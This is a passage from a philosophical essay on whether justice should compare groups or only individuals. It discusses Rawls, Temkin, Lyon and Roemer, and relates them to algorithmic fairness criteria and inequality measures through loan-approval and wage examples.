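| Second officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Third officer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The bank finds that the applicant meets both conditions and grants the loan, although two of its three officers each think she fails one of them. Explaining the decision requires mentioning the bank's procedure as well as the officers' opinions of her. A methodological individualist could answer that the procedure itself consists of people's habits and intentions, and Pettit agrees that a group's judgements can't vary independently of how its members are disposed to behave. But we can be sure that the bank does not matter in its own right without settling that dispute. Lyon reports that Elizabeth Anderson, for example, accepts normative individualism but thinks that methodological individualism would be a problem for a theory of justice.

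The first claim doesn't entail the third either. Classical utilitarians think that only how well individual lives go matters, yet they judge a society by its total well-being, without comparing people's shares. A health officer can also compare groups entirely for the sake of the individual children in them, as when she compares children's average lead levels in two districts to find out where the pipes are leaking.

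In her case, the comparison only provides evidence. It is harder to say whether a gap between groups can be part of what makes a distribution unjust. Philosophers have given several reasons to think it can't.

### Separate lives

People often accept something unpleasant now for a larger benefit later, as when they go to the dentist. Rawls argues in *A Theory of Justice* (1999) that classical utilitarianism extends this reasoning from one life to a whole society. In the utilitarian view he describes, an impartial spectator experiences everyone's desires as his own and seeks the greatest overall satisfaction, as a sensible person would in planning a single life. Rawls objects that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

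Suppose a policy lowers Anna's wellbeing by 3 units and raises Ben's by 5. If one person had both the loss and the gain at different times, that person would end up 2 units better off. But Anna and Ben are two people, so Ben's gain does not compensate Anna, who is left 3 units worse off. *Separateness of Persons*, an article on a website about utilitarianism, describes this point about compensation as the standard reading of the separateness of persons objection to utilitarianism.

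Robert Nozick makes the same argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He denies that any social entity bears a sacrifice for its own later good. There are only "different individual people, with their own individual lives", so using one of them to benefit others benefits only the others. Nozick infers that nobody may use force against an innocent person for the sake of a greater social good, and he builds a libertarian theory on this. Rawls starts from the same premise but arrives at the difference principle, so the separateness of persons does not by itself determine how goods should be distributed. *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* traces the disagreement to the two philosophers' views about which aspects of being a person matter morally.

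Thomas Nagel had also used the idea against utilitarianism, but he rejected Nozick's version of it. Nagel (1981), in *Libertarianism Without Foundations*, replies that one can think it better for ten people to receive a benefit than for one person to, without believing that the ten add up to a larger being. On this view, Anna's lack of compensation does not by itself make the policy wrong. Brink (1993), in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, argues that even a form of utilitarianism can respect the separateness of persons if it gives priority to the worse off. The online essay *Separate people have independent value* goes further, arguing that a theory fully respects people's separateness only if it treats torturing five people as five times as bad as torturing one. Fischer, in *Consequentialism and the separateness of persons*, agrees that subtler forms of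 consequentialism can avoid the usual versions of the separateness objection, and looks for a stronger one.

Even if Rawls is right, his argument is an objection to only one way of using group averages. If the lender takes a loan away from one member of group A and gives it to another, the group's approval rate stays at 60%. A lender that looked only at statistical parity would treat the second member's gain as making up for the first member's loss. Rawls objects to the same reasoning when it is applied to a whole society. A good group average therefore can't prove that the members have what justice requires. But it doesn't follow that only persons' shares are worth comparing, since someone can object that women earn less than men without proposing to trade one woman's loss for another's gain.

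### Whose complaint it is

In *Inequality*, Larry Temkin (2001) finds it clear that individuals, not groups, are the proper objects of moral concern. When he tells people that he works on inequality, they usually ask whether he means inequality between blacks and whites, women and men, or Americans and Ethiopians, and he thinks this question rests on a mistake. In his view, to care about equality is to care about comparative fairness, and it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. The best-off person in an unequal situation has no complaint, the worst-off person has the largest, and a judgement about the whole situation is generally based on these individual complaints. Temkin allows that there may be political and practical reasons to focus on groups when responding to discrimination.

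The size of a person's complaint depends on what they are compared with. According to Cowell and Ebert, Temkin mainly considers three reference points: the best-off person, everyone who is better off, and the average. If three people have 2, 4 and 9 units, the person with 4 falls 5 short of the best-off person but only 1 short of the average.

A theory also needs a rule for combining the complaints. Temkin compares a world where a few people are worse off with one where half are and one where nearly everyone is. Suppose each world has 100 people, and in every world each worse-off person has 10 units less than each better-off person.

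| Number of people worse off | Largest complaint, measured from the average | Sum of complaints, measured from the average | Sum of complaints, measured from the best off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 500 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 990 |

As more people join the worse-off group, inequality becomes less bad by the first measure, worse and then better by the second, and steadily worse by the third. Temkin finds something plausible in all three orderings, and his book on inequality distinguishes at least twelve aspects of it.

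T. M. Scanlon's contractualism also assigns complaints to persons, but it starts from the idea of justification. Roughly, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Only the reasons of single persons count as grounds for rejecting a principle. If a principle would leave one person in agony to spare a million others a moment's annoyance, that person can reasonably reject it, because none of the million has a comparable complaint and their complaints can't be combined. On this view a group has no complaint beyond those of its members. Brink denies that the separateness of persons leads to this kind of theory, but a contractualist might defend the theory on other grounds.

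The main difficulty is that a complaint can belong to a person and still be about a group. A refused applicant may say that the lender approved someone just like her, which is a comparison between two persons. Or she may say that the lender's rules make loans harder for women to get. This is still her own complaint, but she can't state it without mentioning women. Contractualists also need complaints of this general kind. Nobody knows in advance whom a principle will affect, so Scanlon tests principles by the reasons that anyone in a certain position would have.

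Temkin also notices that thinking about complaints can mislead. Egalitarian intuitions are strongest when one person or a small number of people are singled out for bad treatment. He suspects this is one reason people took so long to recognise discrimination against women, who are half the population. In the table, the largest single complaint is only about half as big when 50 people are worse off as when one person is. Anyone who looked only for people faring much worse than the average would therefore be more likely to miss an injustice that half the population shared.

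### The people behind an average

Temkin's best-known argument against comparing groups is that members of the same group differ so much in how well off they are. White people may be much better off than black people on average, while some white people are much worse off than some black people. Someone who cares about inequality should therefore welcome a transfer from a rich white person to a poor black person, or from a rich black person to a poor person of either race. But they should oppose a transfer from a poor white person to a rich black person, unless perhaps there are indirect, long-term reasons for it.

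Suppose the members of one group have 10, 50 and 90 units, and the members of another have 10, 20 and 60. The group averages are 50 and 30. Moving 6 units from the poorest member of the first group to the richest member of the second narrows the gap between the averages from 20 to 16, but leaves someone with only 4 units. Moving 6 units from the richest member of the first group to its poorest member helps someone who has very little, but leaves the gap unchanged. *Incorporating concepts of inequality and inequity into health benefits analysis* lists this problem as a drawback of using group averages, but also notes that they are often the easiest figures to obtain.

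This is a good argument against relying on averages, but one could instead compare, for instance, the poorest fifth of each group or the full range of incomes in both.

Lyon instead replies that people can be privileged in one way and suffer injustice in another. A black banker on Wall Street may find that taxis won't stop for him. An aristocrat who uses a wheelchair can't enter a government building that has no ramp, and neither can any other wheelchair user. If we compared only incomes, the banker and the aristocrat would both rank near the top, and nothing would seem wrong.

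Temkin could answer that he compares more than income. His preferred measure is a broad notion of welfare, which could include being able to enter a public building or get a taxi without humiliation. The banker would then have a personal complaint after all. But a list of personal complaints would still leave out that the banker and many other people have the same complaint for the same reason. Lyon thinks the problem becomes mysterious if one ignores what they have in common.

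A critic might also say that taking differences within groups seriously leads back to comparing persons. If black women can be worse off than both black men and white women, one should compare smaller groups, and with enough attributes every person is a group of one. Lyon answers that a group counts only if its status helps to cause an injustice to many of its members and people could change that status by acting together. This condition gives a reason to stop dividing groups. Lyon accepts that deciding which groups count therefore requires evidence about social causes.

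### Choice and desert

Temkin's egalitarians object only to inequality that people don't deserve. In his view, it is not unfair for parents to be worse off than their children if they freely sacrificed so that their children could live better than they did. It is also not unfair for a prisoner to be worse off than other citizens if the prisoner could have lived as well as they do and freely chose a life of crime.

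Applying this test requires knowing what each person did. Suppose the members of a group have few savings because half lost their jobs and the other half gambled. Any single verdict on whether the group deserves its low savings would be wrong about half its members. Nobody chose the group's average, so it makes little sense to ask who is responsible for it.

Some groups, however, can make choices. Pettit describes how medieval lawyers came to treat guilds, cities and universities as artificial persons with rights and responsibilities of their own. The bank with three loan officers can also act on a judgement that most of the officers reject. But women or black Americans have no common procedure for making decisions, so they can't be at fault as a group. The argument is therefore strong for the groups that fairness criteria usually compare.

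The more serious objection is that people do not control the conditions under which they choose. Lyon points out that laws, customs and economic opportunities affect which options people see and what they tend to want. If employers and families expect mothers to look after children, many women will work part-time and have lower incomes when they apply for a loan. A theory based only on individual choices leaves out why many more women than men choose part-time work. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, admits that it is extremely difficult to tell which inequalities are unfair, and that a full answer might require solving the problem of free will.

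Comparing men and women can help here, because decisions that people made independently of their sex would rarely differ so sharply between the two groups. The comparison can't show whether any one woman wanted part-time work for reasons of her own. Someone who thinks justice depends on responsibility would use the comparison as evidence about persons.

### When a group holds the claim

Giving a claim to a group can harm some of its members, because someone has to exercise the claim on the group's behalf. Nozick touches on this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he thinks the case against aggression is stronger for individuals than for nations, because outsiders might legitimately step in to protect a nation's members. A nation's right to be left alone can therefore shelter a government that mistreats its citizens. A religious minority's right to run its own schools could similarly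 let its leaders give girls a worse education than boys.

The same thing could happen with loans. Suppose group B as a whole had a claim to 60 loans, enough to match group A's approval rate, and a council of its leading members decided who got them. The council could give every loan to its friends, and statistical parity would still hold.

Will Kymlicka, a philosopher who defends some minority rights, answers this worry by distinguishing between protecting a group from outsiders and letting it restrict its own members. He generally supports the first and opposes the second. The two can be hard to separate. An indigenous community's rule against selling its land to outsiders protects the community from being bought out, but it also restricts a member who wants to sell.

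Comparing groups, however, doesn't require giving any group a claim, or a council to exercise it. A regulator that finds group B's refusal rate suspiciously high can order the lender to reconsider each applicant it refused. Lyon argues only that a judgement about a group's position gives people some reason to act, and leaves open whether groups have rights. The worry about leaders is a good reason to be careful about group rights, but it isn't an objection to comparing groups in this way.

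### The individual and the state

Many theories of justice also owe their focus on persons to the social contract tradition, in which philosophers ask what terms of government free individuals would accept. Rawls writes that his original position, in which people choose principles of justice from an initial situation of equality, corresponds to the state of nature in older versions of the theory. One argument behind the tradition is that a state taxes and jails particular people and claims the allegiance of each of them, so it seems to owe each of them a justification. Nozick argues that because a state claims its citizens' allegiance, it must be scrupulously neutral between them.

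In this picture the parties are individuals and the state, not sexes, races or classes. These groups are absent even though some contract theorists accepted collective agents. Pettit describes how the fourteenth-century lawyers Bartolus of Sassoferrato and Baldus de Ubaldis applied the idea of a corporation to a whole political people, and he finds later versions of this view in Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau. Their opponents regarded the people as a crowd of individuals, and that view became dominant in the nineteenth century. Both sides were arguing about whether all the citizens formed a single body, not whether some of them had claims against others as members of a group.

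The contract tradition is a weaker argument for comparing only persons than the other reasons are. It helps to explain why philosophers overlooked groups, but they may have been wrong to do so. If only men took part in a contract, it could be fair to all of them and still leave women with nothing. A contract theorist can rightly reply that the contract should include every person, but this doesn't show that those persons would agree to compare only their individual shares.

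Pettit argues that Rawls saw a people as neither a single agent nor an aggregate, and illustrates the difference with an example of Nozick's. Several Robinson Crusoes, each alone on an island, discover that the others exist. Nozick thinks they have the same basic claims on one another as people who live together. Rawls thinks claims of distributive justice arise from social cooperation, because people who cooperate produce benefits that they must divide fairly. If living in certain relations can give people claims that the islanders lack, relations between members of different groups might do so too. Rawls also compares representative persons, who stand for social positions, rather than particular citizens.

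### Lyon's argument from people nobody can yet identify

Lyon accepts that only persons ultimately matter but argues that moral judgements can also be about groups. Lyon starts from the fact that relations between groups last a long time. Laws, customs, stereotypes and inherited wealth affect what it is like to belong to a group, for future members as well as present ones. In the twentieth century, women in some countries changed what people expected of them at home and at work. This also changed the lives of women who had not yet been born, whom nobody could have listed at the time. Lyon concludes that one can validly judge the position of women as a group, provided that people can change it.

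In one example, labour regulators visit a company and find that its owners have too much power over its workers, so they propose a law that gives workers a say in how companies are run. Before the law takes effect, two of the owners lose their positions and take factory jobs at another firm. Years later, the daughter of a third owner starts work at the same firm. All three benefit from the law. This would look like a mistake if the regulators had been concerned only about the particular workers they met, since two of the people who benefit were owners at the time, but not if they were concerned about workers as a group.

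The obvious reply is that "workers" is shorthand, and that the regulators cared about each person who would be a worker once the law took effect, whoever that turned out to be. Lyon answers that this is the same as caring about the group, because "whoever" does not refer to any particular person and even leaves the number of people open. The choice between the two descriptions is then, as Lyon says, a fairly superficial matter of language. But an individualist can accept this. If both descriptions mean the same thing, the example gives no reason to think that a group can suffer a wrong beyond the wrongs to its members.

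Lyon also relies on Caspar Hare's distinction between making things better for particular people and making things better for whoever fits a description. A cancer drug discovered in 2019 may not make life better for the particular people who have cancer in 2039, because without the discovery history would have gone differently, and those people might never have become ill or been born. The drug still makes things better for cancer patients, whoever they are. This seems right, but it works for any description, including "people who own a red car". One can want things to go well for future cancer patients without thinking that justice should compare them with everyone else. So the fact that nobody can yet identify a group's members doesn't explain why some groups matter to justice and others don't.

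The relation between the groups is a better candidate. The regulators object to the owners' power over the workers, and they could object to it even if the workers were well paid. An individualist can describe this too, by saying that each worker is subject to some owner's power. Explaining why people are in such relations without mentioning groups is harder. Lyon considers the suggestion that being black, as a personal characteristic, puts someone at greater risk of police violence, and replies that skin colour carries this risk only because institutions gave a whole group an inferior status. If Lyon is right, explaining the harm requires mentioning the group, which counts against methodological individualism but is compatible with the view that only the harm to persons matters.

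Lyon's argument is stronger against the claim that justice should compare only persons' shares. Suppose a bank requires married women, but not married men, to get their spouse's signature before they can borrow. Of the 200 married women who apply this year, 10 fail to get a loan because of the rule. If we look only at these applicants, we will count 10 losses and miss the women who didn't apply because of the rule, as well as those who would apply in twenty years. An individualist can include these women by estimating how they would fare with and without the rule. But since nobody knows who the future applicants will be, the estimate has to compare what any married woman can expect with what any married man can. Spelling out the shorthand about future persons therefore means comparing social positions.

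That comparison is still for the sake of persons, and it doesn't show which figures to compare. Future applicants will differ from one another as much as present ones do, and Lyon treats group membership as only one of many things that affect how a life goes. Approval rates might be a poor measure of the women's position. If nearly all husbands signed, the bank could approve men and women at the same rate even though every married woman would still need her husband's permission to borrow.

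## Theories that compare social positions: Rawls and Roemer

Rawls's theory of justice also relies on comparing social positions, though philosophers often treat it as a theory about individuals. Rawls explains that when his principles mention persons, they refer to "representative persons", who stand for everyone in a social position such as unskilled worker.

### Positions in the basic structure

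For Rawls, the primary subject of justice is the basic structure of society, the way the major institutions distribute rights and duties and divide the benefits of cooperation. His examples of major institutions include competitive markets, private property in the means of production and the monogamous family. He begins with these institutions because they favour some starting places in life over others, and people don't choose where they start.

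Rawls doesn't intend his principles for dividing particular goods among specific people, and he warns that intuitions about such cases may be a poor guide to designing a society. A lender's choice among 200 applicants looks more like such a case. The principles would apply to the rules on credit, property and schooling that affect who can repay, but they wouldn't determine which of the 200 should get a loan.

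Rawls compares a just basic structure to fair gambling. If people freely make fair bets, the final distribution of cash is fair, whatever it is. Under just institutions, nobody needs to track how particular people are doing relative to one another. A complaint against the institutions must be made from the standpoint of a relevant social position. Temkin would say that anyone undeservedly worse off than others has a complaint, but Rawls would say that an unskilled worker has one only if unskilled workers in general could object to the rules.

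To illustrate the difference principle, Rawls compares people who start out in the entrepreneurial class with people who start out as unskilled workers. He measures their prospects in "primary goods", such as income and opportunities, which people want whatever their plans. Suppose a society can choose among three arrangements, with these lifetime prospects:

| Arrangement | Entrepreneurs | Unskilled workers |
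|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate incentives | 50 | 30 |
| Large incentives | 90 | 27 |

The difference principle selects moderate incentives because they give the workers the best prospects. Some workers will end up with more than 30 and some with less, but the principle is about what the position offers. Rawls suggests defining the least advantaged as either everyone with roughly an unskilled worker's income and wealth or less, or everyone with less than half the median. He admits that any such line is somewhat arbitrary.

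### When sex or race defines a position

Rawls thinks most people hold two relevant positions, as equal citizens and as members of an income class. He adds others if a society assigns unequal basic rights according to fixed natural characteristics, and mentions sex, race and culture. If men have greater basic rights than women, for example, the inequality is just only if it benefits women and is acceptable from their standpoint. He expects that such inequalities will almost never pass this test, so a just society would not ordinarily need the extra positions.

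A law requiring wives to get their husbands' signatures before borrowing would probably make sex a relevant position. Suppose the legislature repeals the law, but women still earn far less than men because of employers' habits. Nobody now has lesser basic rights, so it is unclear whether the passage still applies. If it doesn't, women can object only as citizens or as members of an income class.

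They might instead appeal to fair equality of opportunity, the other part of Rawls's second principle. Formal equality of opportunity gives everyone the same legal right to apply for a position. Rawls also requires that people with the same talent, and the same willingness to use it, have the same prospects whatever their initial place in society:

P(success | talent, willingness, class A) = P(success | talent, willingness, class B)

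Rawls's fair equality of opportunity resembles the equal opportunity criterion of Hardt and colleagues, with talent and willingness in place of the true outcome, and it also compares groups. Suppose each of two classes has 100 equally gifted and motivated children, and 40 from each class enter a profession. The condition holds even if, because of their families, half the children in each class had a 70% chance of entering and the other half had a 10% chance. Rawls says explicitly that opportunity can be equal between "sectors" of society while individuals' chances remain unequal.

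The sectors Rawls has in mind are mainly economic classes. If black children have worse prospects than equally gifted and motivated white children from the same class, a comparison between classes won't reveal it. But the phrase "initial place in the social system" is broad enough to include race and sex, and many readers take it that way.

Fair equality of opportunity has priority over the difference principle. Suppose reserving management jobs for a few families would raise the unskilled workers' prospects from 30 to 33. The difference principle alone would favour doing so, but the priority rule forbids it unless opening the jobs to everyone would leave the excluded people with even fewer opportunities. Rawls uses this rule against the argument, which he finds in Burke and Hegel, that a hereditary ruling class benefits everyone. He argues that people shut out of such positions lose more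 than income, because skilled and responsible work is itself a major human good. Late in life he became unsure whether the priority should be this strict.

Fair equality of opportunity doesn't require equal results for races or sexes. *Rawlsian Affirmative Action* (Taylor 2009) says that Rawls hardly mentioned affirmative action in print. It cites Samuel Freeman's report that in lectures Rawls did not count preferential treatment for disadvantaged minorities as part of this principle, and thought the two might be incompatible.

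### From positions to persons

Hertweck and colleagues claim that later analytic philosophers adopted a more abstract idea of justice, detached from sociological categories, and that this made injustice to groups harder to discuss. They don't support this with any history of the debate, but the claim is plausible. In Rawls's diagrams, x₁ and x₂ are the most and least favoured representative persons. If we read them as two individuals, they become the people in examples like Vallentyne's. Such examples leave out the institutions that led to each person's share, so a philosopher who uses only these examples has little reason to ask whether the people with the smaller shares are mostly women.

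However, abstraction alone is not to blame. Luck egalitarians also belong to this later debate, and they can count race and sex as matters of luck. *A Theory of Justice*, which does compare positions, contains very little about race or sex. Critics objected to its treatment of groups within four years of its publication in 1971.

### Ethnic groups, families and race

Van Dyke (1975), in *Justice as Fairness: For Groups?*, objects that Rawls generally assumes an ethnically homogeneous society. Almost all states contain several ethnic groups, and many treat individuals differently according to their group by giving special rights to indigenous peoples, cultural minorities or groups that have suffered discrimination. Van Dyke concludes that a theory about the individual and the state can neither account for such practices nor help anyone decide about them.

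The lack of guidance is a more serious problem than a failure to accommodate every existing practice, since some practices may be unjust. Suppose a country bars outsiders from buying land in an indigenous people's territory. If this counts as an inequality of basic rights, the outsiders have the lesser right, so applying Rawls's test would mean checking whether the rule benefits them. But people usually defend such rules as protection for the indigenous people.

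The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin raised a related problem about women in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). Rawls includes the family in the basic structure but does not examine whether families are internally just. In the original edition of his book, the people who choose the principles of justice do so as heads of families, and Okin argued that this hides the division of work and power between spouses. Suppose a husband earns 80,000 a year and his wife, who gave up her job to raise their children, earns nothing. Both are comfortable by the measure of household income, but a divorce could leave her poor while he keeps his salary. She also has less say during the marriage because she has more to lose by leaving.

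When Rawls discusses opportunity, he treats the family mainly as a source of unequal starts for children, which is a comparison between households. Okin was concerned with inequality within households. She still used his method, and thought that people who didn't know their own sex would choose principles that also covered the division of work at home.

According to Singer and Banerjee's *Rawls, Race, and the Problem of the Basic Structure*, Rawls later revised his theory in response to concerns about gender but made no similar change about race. They summarise a dispute between the philosophers Charles Mills and Tommie Shelby about whether this matters. Mills blames Rawls's reliance on ideal theory, which works out principles for a society where everyone complies with them. Suppose a country has abolished racial segregation, but the families that segregation kept from buying houses have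 little to leave their children. Principles for a society that never had segregation don't settle what anyone owes these families now.

Shelby answers that Rawls abstracts from race to keep racial bias out of the principles, and that the theory rules out treating members of any race as less than full moral persons. He concedes that the theory addresses compensation less fully, but doesn't think this undermines the theory. Rawls later acknowledged that he had left out existing discrimination, but replied that an omission is not necessarily a fault. He thought the theory should be judged by whether it could justify institutions that secure equality for women and minorities.

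Fair equality of opportunity gives Shelby's side a good argument if race counts as part of a person's starting place. Equally gifted and motivated children of different races should then have equal prospects, so the country in the example is still unjust. Mills's objection still partly holds, because the principle doesn't determine who must pay for equalising those prospects, or whether past victims have a further claim.

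Singer and Banerjee instead see the problem in Rawls's focus on the basic structure. They argue that his principles apply only to the main institutions of the state, and so don't reach political parties, trade unions and universities, which helped to maintain racial hierarchy in the United States. This reading of Rawls seems too narrow, since he also includes markets and families. It is still unclear whether a single union or bank belongs to the basic structure, even if the labour and credit markets do.

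### Roemer's types and ranks

Fair equality of opportunity compares people who are equally willing to use their talents. Rawls admits that willingness to make an effort depends on family and social circumstances. If bad schools discourage most poor children, the few who stay motivated might still do as well as motivated rich children, which would satisfy the principle.

The economist John Roemer proposed a way to deal with this. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) describes his proposal and applies it to classifiers. Roemer sorts people into types, where people of the same type share the same unchosen circumstances, such as their parents' education. "Effort" covers everything people are accountable for. A type's distribution of effort is a fact about the type, so Roemer doesn't hold any member responsible for it.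 He instead measures each person's effort by their rank within their own type, and opportunity is equal when people at the same rank in different types have the same outcomes.

Suppose three people have parents who went to university (type 1) and three have parents who did not (type 2). They studied for different numbers of hours a week, and their incomes, in thousands, now depend on both hours and type. A government can redistribute income without changing the total of 180. In the last three columns, the first figure is for type 1 and the second for type 2.

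| Rank within type | Hours, type 1 | Hours, type 2 | Income now | Equal income for equal hours | Equal income for equal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10 | 5 | 30; 10 | 25; 15 | 20; 20 |
| Middle | 15 | 10 | 40; 20 | 35; 25 | 30; 30 |
| Highest | 20 | 15 | 50; 30 | 45; 35 | 40; 40 |

At present, people of type 2 earn 10 less than people of type 1 who studied for the same number of hours. Correcting this reduces the gap between people of the same rank from 20 to 10. The remaining 10 is there because people of type 2 studied less, and Roemer's rule removes it too. Within each type, people who studied more still earn more.

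Heidari and colleagues call the version that compares hours Rawlsian and the version that compares ranks luck egalitarian. With F for the distribution of outcomes, c and c′ for any two types, e for the amount of effort and π for rank, the two conditions are

F(outcome | c, e) = F(outcome | c′, e), for every amount of effort e

F(outcome | c, π) = F(outcome | c′, π), for every rank π

If outcomes are equal at every rank, as the second condition requires, all types must have the same overall distribution of outcomes, because each type has the same share of its members in each tenth of its own ranking. In the example, both types average 30. So although Roemer's theory is about persons, anyone who accepts his model and regards race as a circumstance has to treat any racial gap in average outcomes as a sign of unequal opportunity.

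The reason depends on the assumption that people of the same rank are equally deserving. The middle person of type 1 and the top person of type 2 both studied for 15 hours, but under the last column the first earns 30 and the second earns 40. The person of type 1 could object that some people of type 2 preferred to study less, which made it easier to reach the top of that type. Roemer rules out this explanation by attributing the whole difference between the types to circumstance.

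The results also depend on how finely one divides people into types. If the lowest-ranked person of type 2 studied for only five hours because she was caring for a sick parent, her rank reflects bad luck. One could give carers their own type, but if one keeps subdividing until each person has a separate type, everyone has the same rank and the rule requires equal incomes. According to Heidari and colleagues, Roemer suggested that each society decide democratically what counts as a circumstance.

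### What each group criterion assumes

Heidari and colleagues use these two conditions to interpret group fairness criteria. They compare what a person gets with what the person ought to get on the basis of things for which they are accountable. The difference, which they call the person's advantage, is positive for someone who gets more than they deserve and negative for someone who gets less. Equality of opportunity then requires that equally deserving people have the same prospect of each advantage, whichever group they belong to. Each criterion follows from a different assumption about what people deserve and what they get:

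| Criterion | What each person deserves | What each person gets | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The same as everyone else | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Equalized odds | The decision that matches their true outcome | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | The same as everyone else | An error or no error | Rawlsian |
| Predictive value parity | The outcome the classifier predicts | Their true outcome | Luck egalitarian |

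Under equalized odds, the lender's 90 repayers all deserve loans and the 110 defaulters don't. A refused repayer has an advantage of −1 and an approved defaulter has +1. Repayers face the same risk of −1 in both groups, but defaulters have a better chance of +1 in group A. The comparison is fair only if everyone is equally accountable for whether they would repay. The worker in Kusner and colleagues' example is less accountable, since she would default because a prejudiced employer turned her away. Heidari and colleagues require that a person's group not affect what the person deserves, so their framework doesn't justify equalized odds where racism affects repayment.

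Statistical parity makes the opposite assumption, that differences in repayment should not affect who deserves a loan. Heidari and colleagues illustrate this assumption with patients who all deserve the right decision about an invasive examination. But healthy patients are better off without one, so the example supports equal chances of a correct decision rather than equal chances of an examination. As they point out, equal accuracy has the drawback of treating errors in a person's favour like errors against them, so an employee whose salary is too high would count the same as one whose salary is too low.

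Predictive value parity requires that approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups, and that refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate in both groups. To derive it, Heidari and colleagues assume that people are accountable for their predicted risk and that their benefit comes from the true outcome. They defend the first assumption with the example of drunk driving, where the law punishes equally dangerous drivers alike whether or not they cause an accident. Both assumptions hold in their example of an online course that predicts from students' study habits whether they will pass an exam. Students benefit from passing, because anyone who fails must wait a year to try again, and the prediction only helps them decide when to sit the exam. The second assumption is much less plausible in lending, because the benefit applicants want from the lender is the loan.

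Heidari and colleagues' derivation also has a gap, because it treats "approved" as the same rank in both groups, which is correct only if the approval rates are equal. The lender approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so the applicant at the middle rank is approved in group A and refused in group B. Roemer's rule would compare these two people, whereas predictive value parity compares approved applicants in one group with approved applicants in the other.

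They conclude that the impossibility results reflect incompatible moral assumptions, and that there is often no moral reason to want both equalized odds and predictive value parity at once. This resembles Binns's view of the conflict between individual and group fairness. Their argument works if desert is the only reason to want either criterion. But a judge might want a risk label to be equally reliable for every group without believing that defendants deserve whatever the label predicts.

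For tasks beyond yes-or-no classification, Heidari and colleagues propose choosing the model that gives the worst-off group the highest average benefit, subject to a limit on prediction error. They tested this on crime data from 1,994 American communities. A method that reduced the gaps in prediction error between majority-white and other communities left the worse-off group with a much lower average benefit than their method did. Because they invented the formulas for benefit, the experiment shows that closing error gaps can harm a disadvantaged group, but not that it usually does. Their measure averages over all the ranks in a group, as one of Roemer's proposals does, so in the income example it would treat incomes of 0, 30 and 60 in type 2 as no worse than 20, 30 and 40.

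## Why a pattern among persons does not show a group's position

A list of persons' shares shows how badly some people are doing, which a group average can hide, but it omits which group those people belong to. The lender in the loan example approves 60 people in group A and 30 in group B. Suppose a second lender with the same 200 applicants approves 45 in each group. If 1 stands for a loan and 0 for a refusal, each lender's decisions form a list of 90 ones and 110 zeros. Anyone applying a principle that depends only on the list must therefore judge the two lenders alike.

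### Anonymity

Economists call this property anonymity: the verdict on a distribution stays the same whoever holds which share. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, state it as a condition on measures of inequality. With I for the measure and b₁ to bₙ for the benefits of n people, the condition is

I(b₁, b₂, …, bₙ) = I(b₍₁₎, b₍₂₎, …, b₍ₙ₎)

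where the right-hand side has the same benefits sorted from lowest to highest. Sorting removes the information about who has what, so the measure can't depend on it.

The condition is attractive because it expresses a kind of impartiality. A principle that ranked 10 for Anna and 20 for Ben above the reverse, with nothing else to tell them apart, would favour Ben only because he is Ben.

All the usual distributive patterns are anonymous when applied to persons' shares alone, because each can be assessed using only the sorted list of shares. This is also true of leximin, which refines maximin by comparing the second-lowest shares when the lowest are equal, then the third-lowest, and so on.

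Hertweck and colleagues give an example with two groups of three people, A and B, where group B is marginalised. In the first case, group A earns 10, 30 and 50 euros an hour and group B earns 20, 40 and 60. In the second case, the six wages are the same, but group B earns the three lowest and group A the three highest.

| Pattern | What one calculates | Result in both cases |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Highest wage minus lowest | 50 |
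| Sufficiency, with 25 as enough | Number of people below 25 | 2 |
| Priority, with square roots as weights | Sum of the square roots | 34.3 |
| Maximin | Lowest wage | 10 |
| Leximin | Wages in ascending order | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 |

Hertweck and colleagues point this out for maximin and leximin, and it also holds for the other three patterns. They think someone who cares about both the worst off and injustice to groups should prefer the first case, and they base their test for such injustice on this judgement.

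A measure can give up anonymity without favouring one group. For example, the gap between the groups' average wages is 10 euros in the first case. If the two groups traded all their wages, the gap would still be 10, so this measure is impartial between groups. It is not anonymous between persons, because the gap would shrink to 3.3 if only Anna and Berta traded wages.

The example alone does not prove that the group pattern makes the second case worse. Hertweck and colleagues also stipulate that the groups are about equal in talent and motivation and that the inequality comes from unequal opportunities. They need to stipulate this because, with only six people, random assignment would give group B the three lowest wages one time in twenty. A defender of person-based theories can therefore say that the unequal opportunities are the injustice and the wages are only evidence of them.

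### Splitting inequality into two parts

Even someone who thinks group gaps are only evidence needs a way to measure them. One method divides total inequality into a part between groups and a part within them. With n for the number of people, μ for the average share, and n_g and μ_g for the size and average of group g, the variance divides as follows:

total variance = Σ (n_g/n)(μ_g − μ)² + Σ (n_g/n) × (variance within g)

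The first sum is the variance that would remain if everyone received their group's average. In the wage example, the overall average is 35.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Average wage, groups A and B | 30; 40 | 50; 20 |
| Total variance | 291.7 | 291.7 |
| Between groups | 25 (9%) | 225 (77%) |
| Within groups | 266.7 (91%) | 66.7 (23%) |

The total is anonymous and the two parts are not, since nobody can calculate them without knowing who belongs to which group.

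Not every measure of inequality divides this way. The Gini coefficient, probably the best-known one, does not. Speicher and colleagues use a family that does, the generalised entropy indices:

E(b₁, …, bₙ) = [1/(nα(α − 1))] × Σ [(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1]

The user of the index chooses α, which can be any number except 0 or 1. With α = 2, the index is the variance divided by twice the square of the average. For the wages, it is 291.7/2,450, or about 0.119, in both cases, and the percentages in the table stay the same. As with variance, the between-group part is the value the index would have if everyone had their group's average. The within-group part is the sum of the groups' own indexes, each weighted by (n_g/n)(μ_g/μ)^α.

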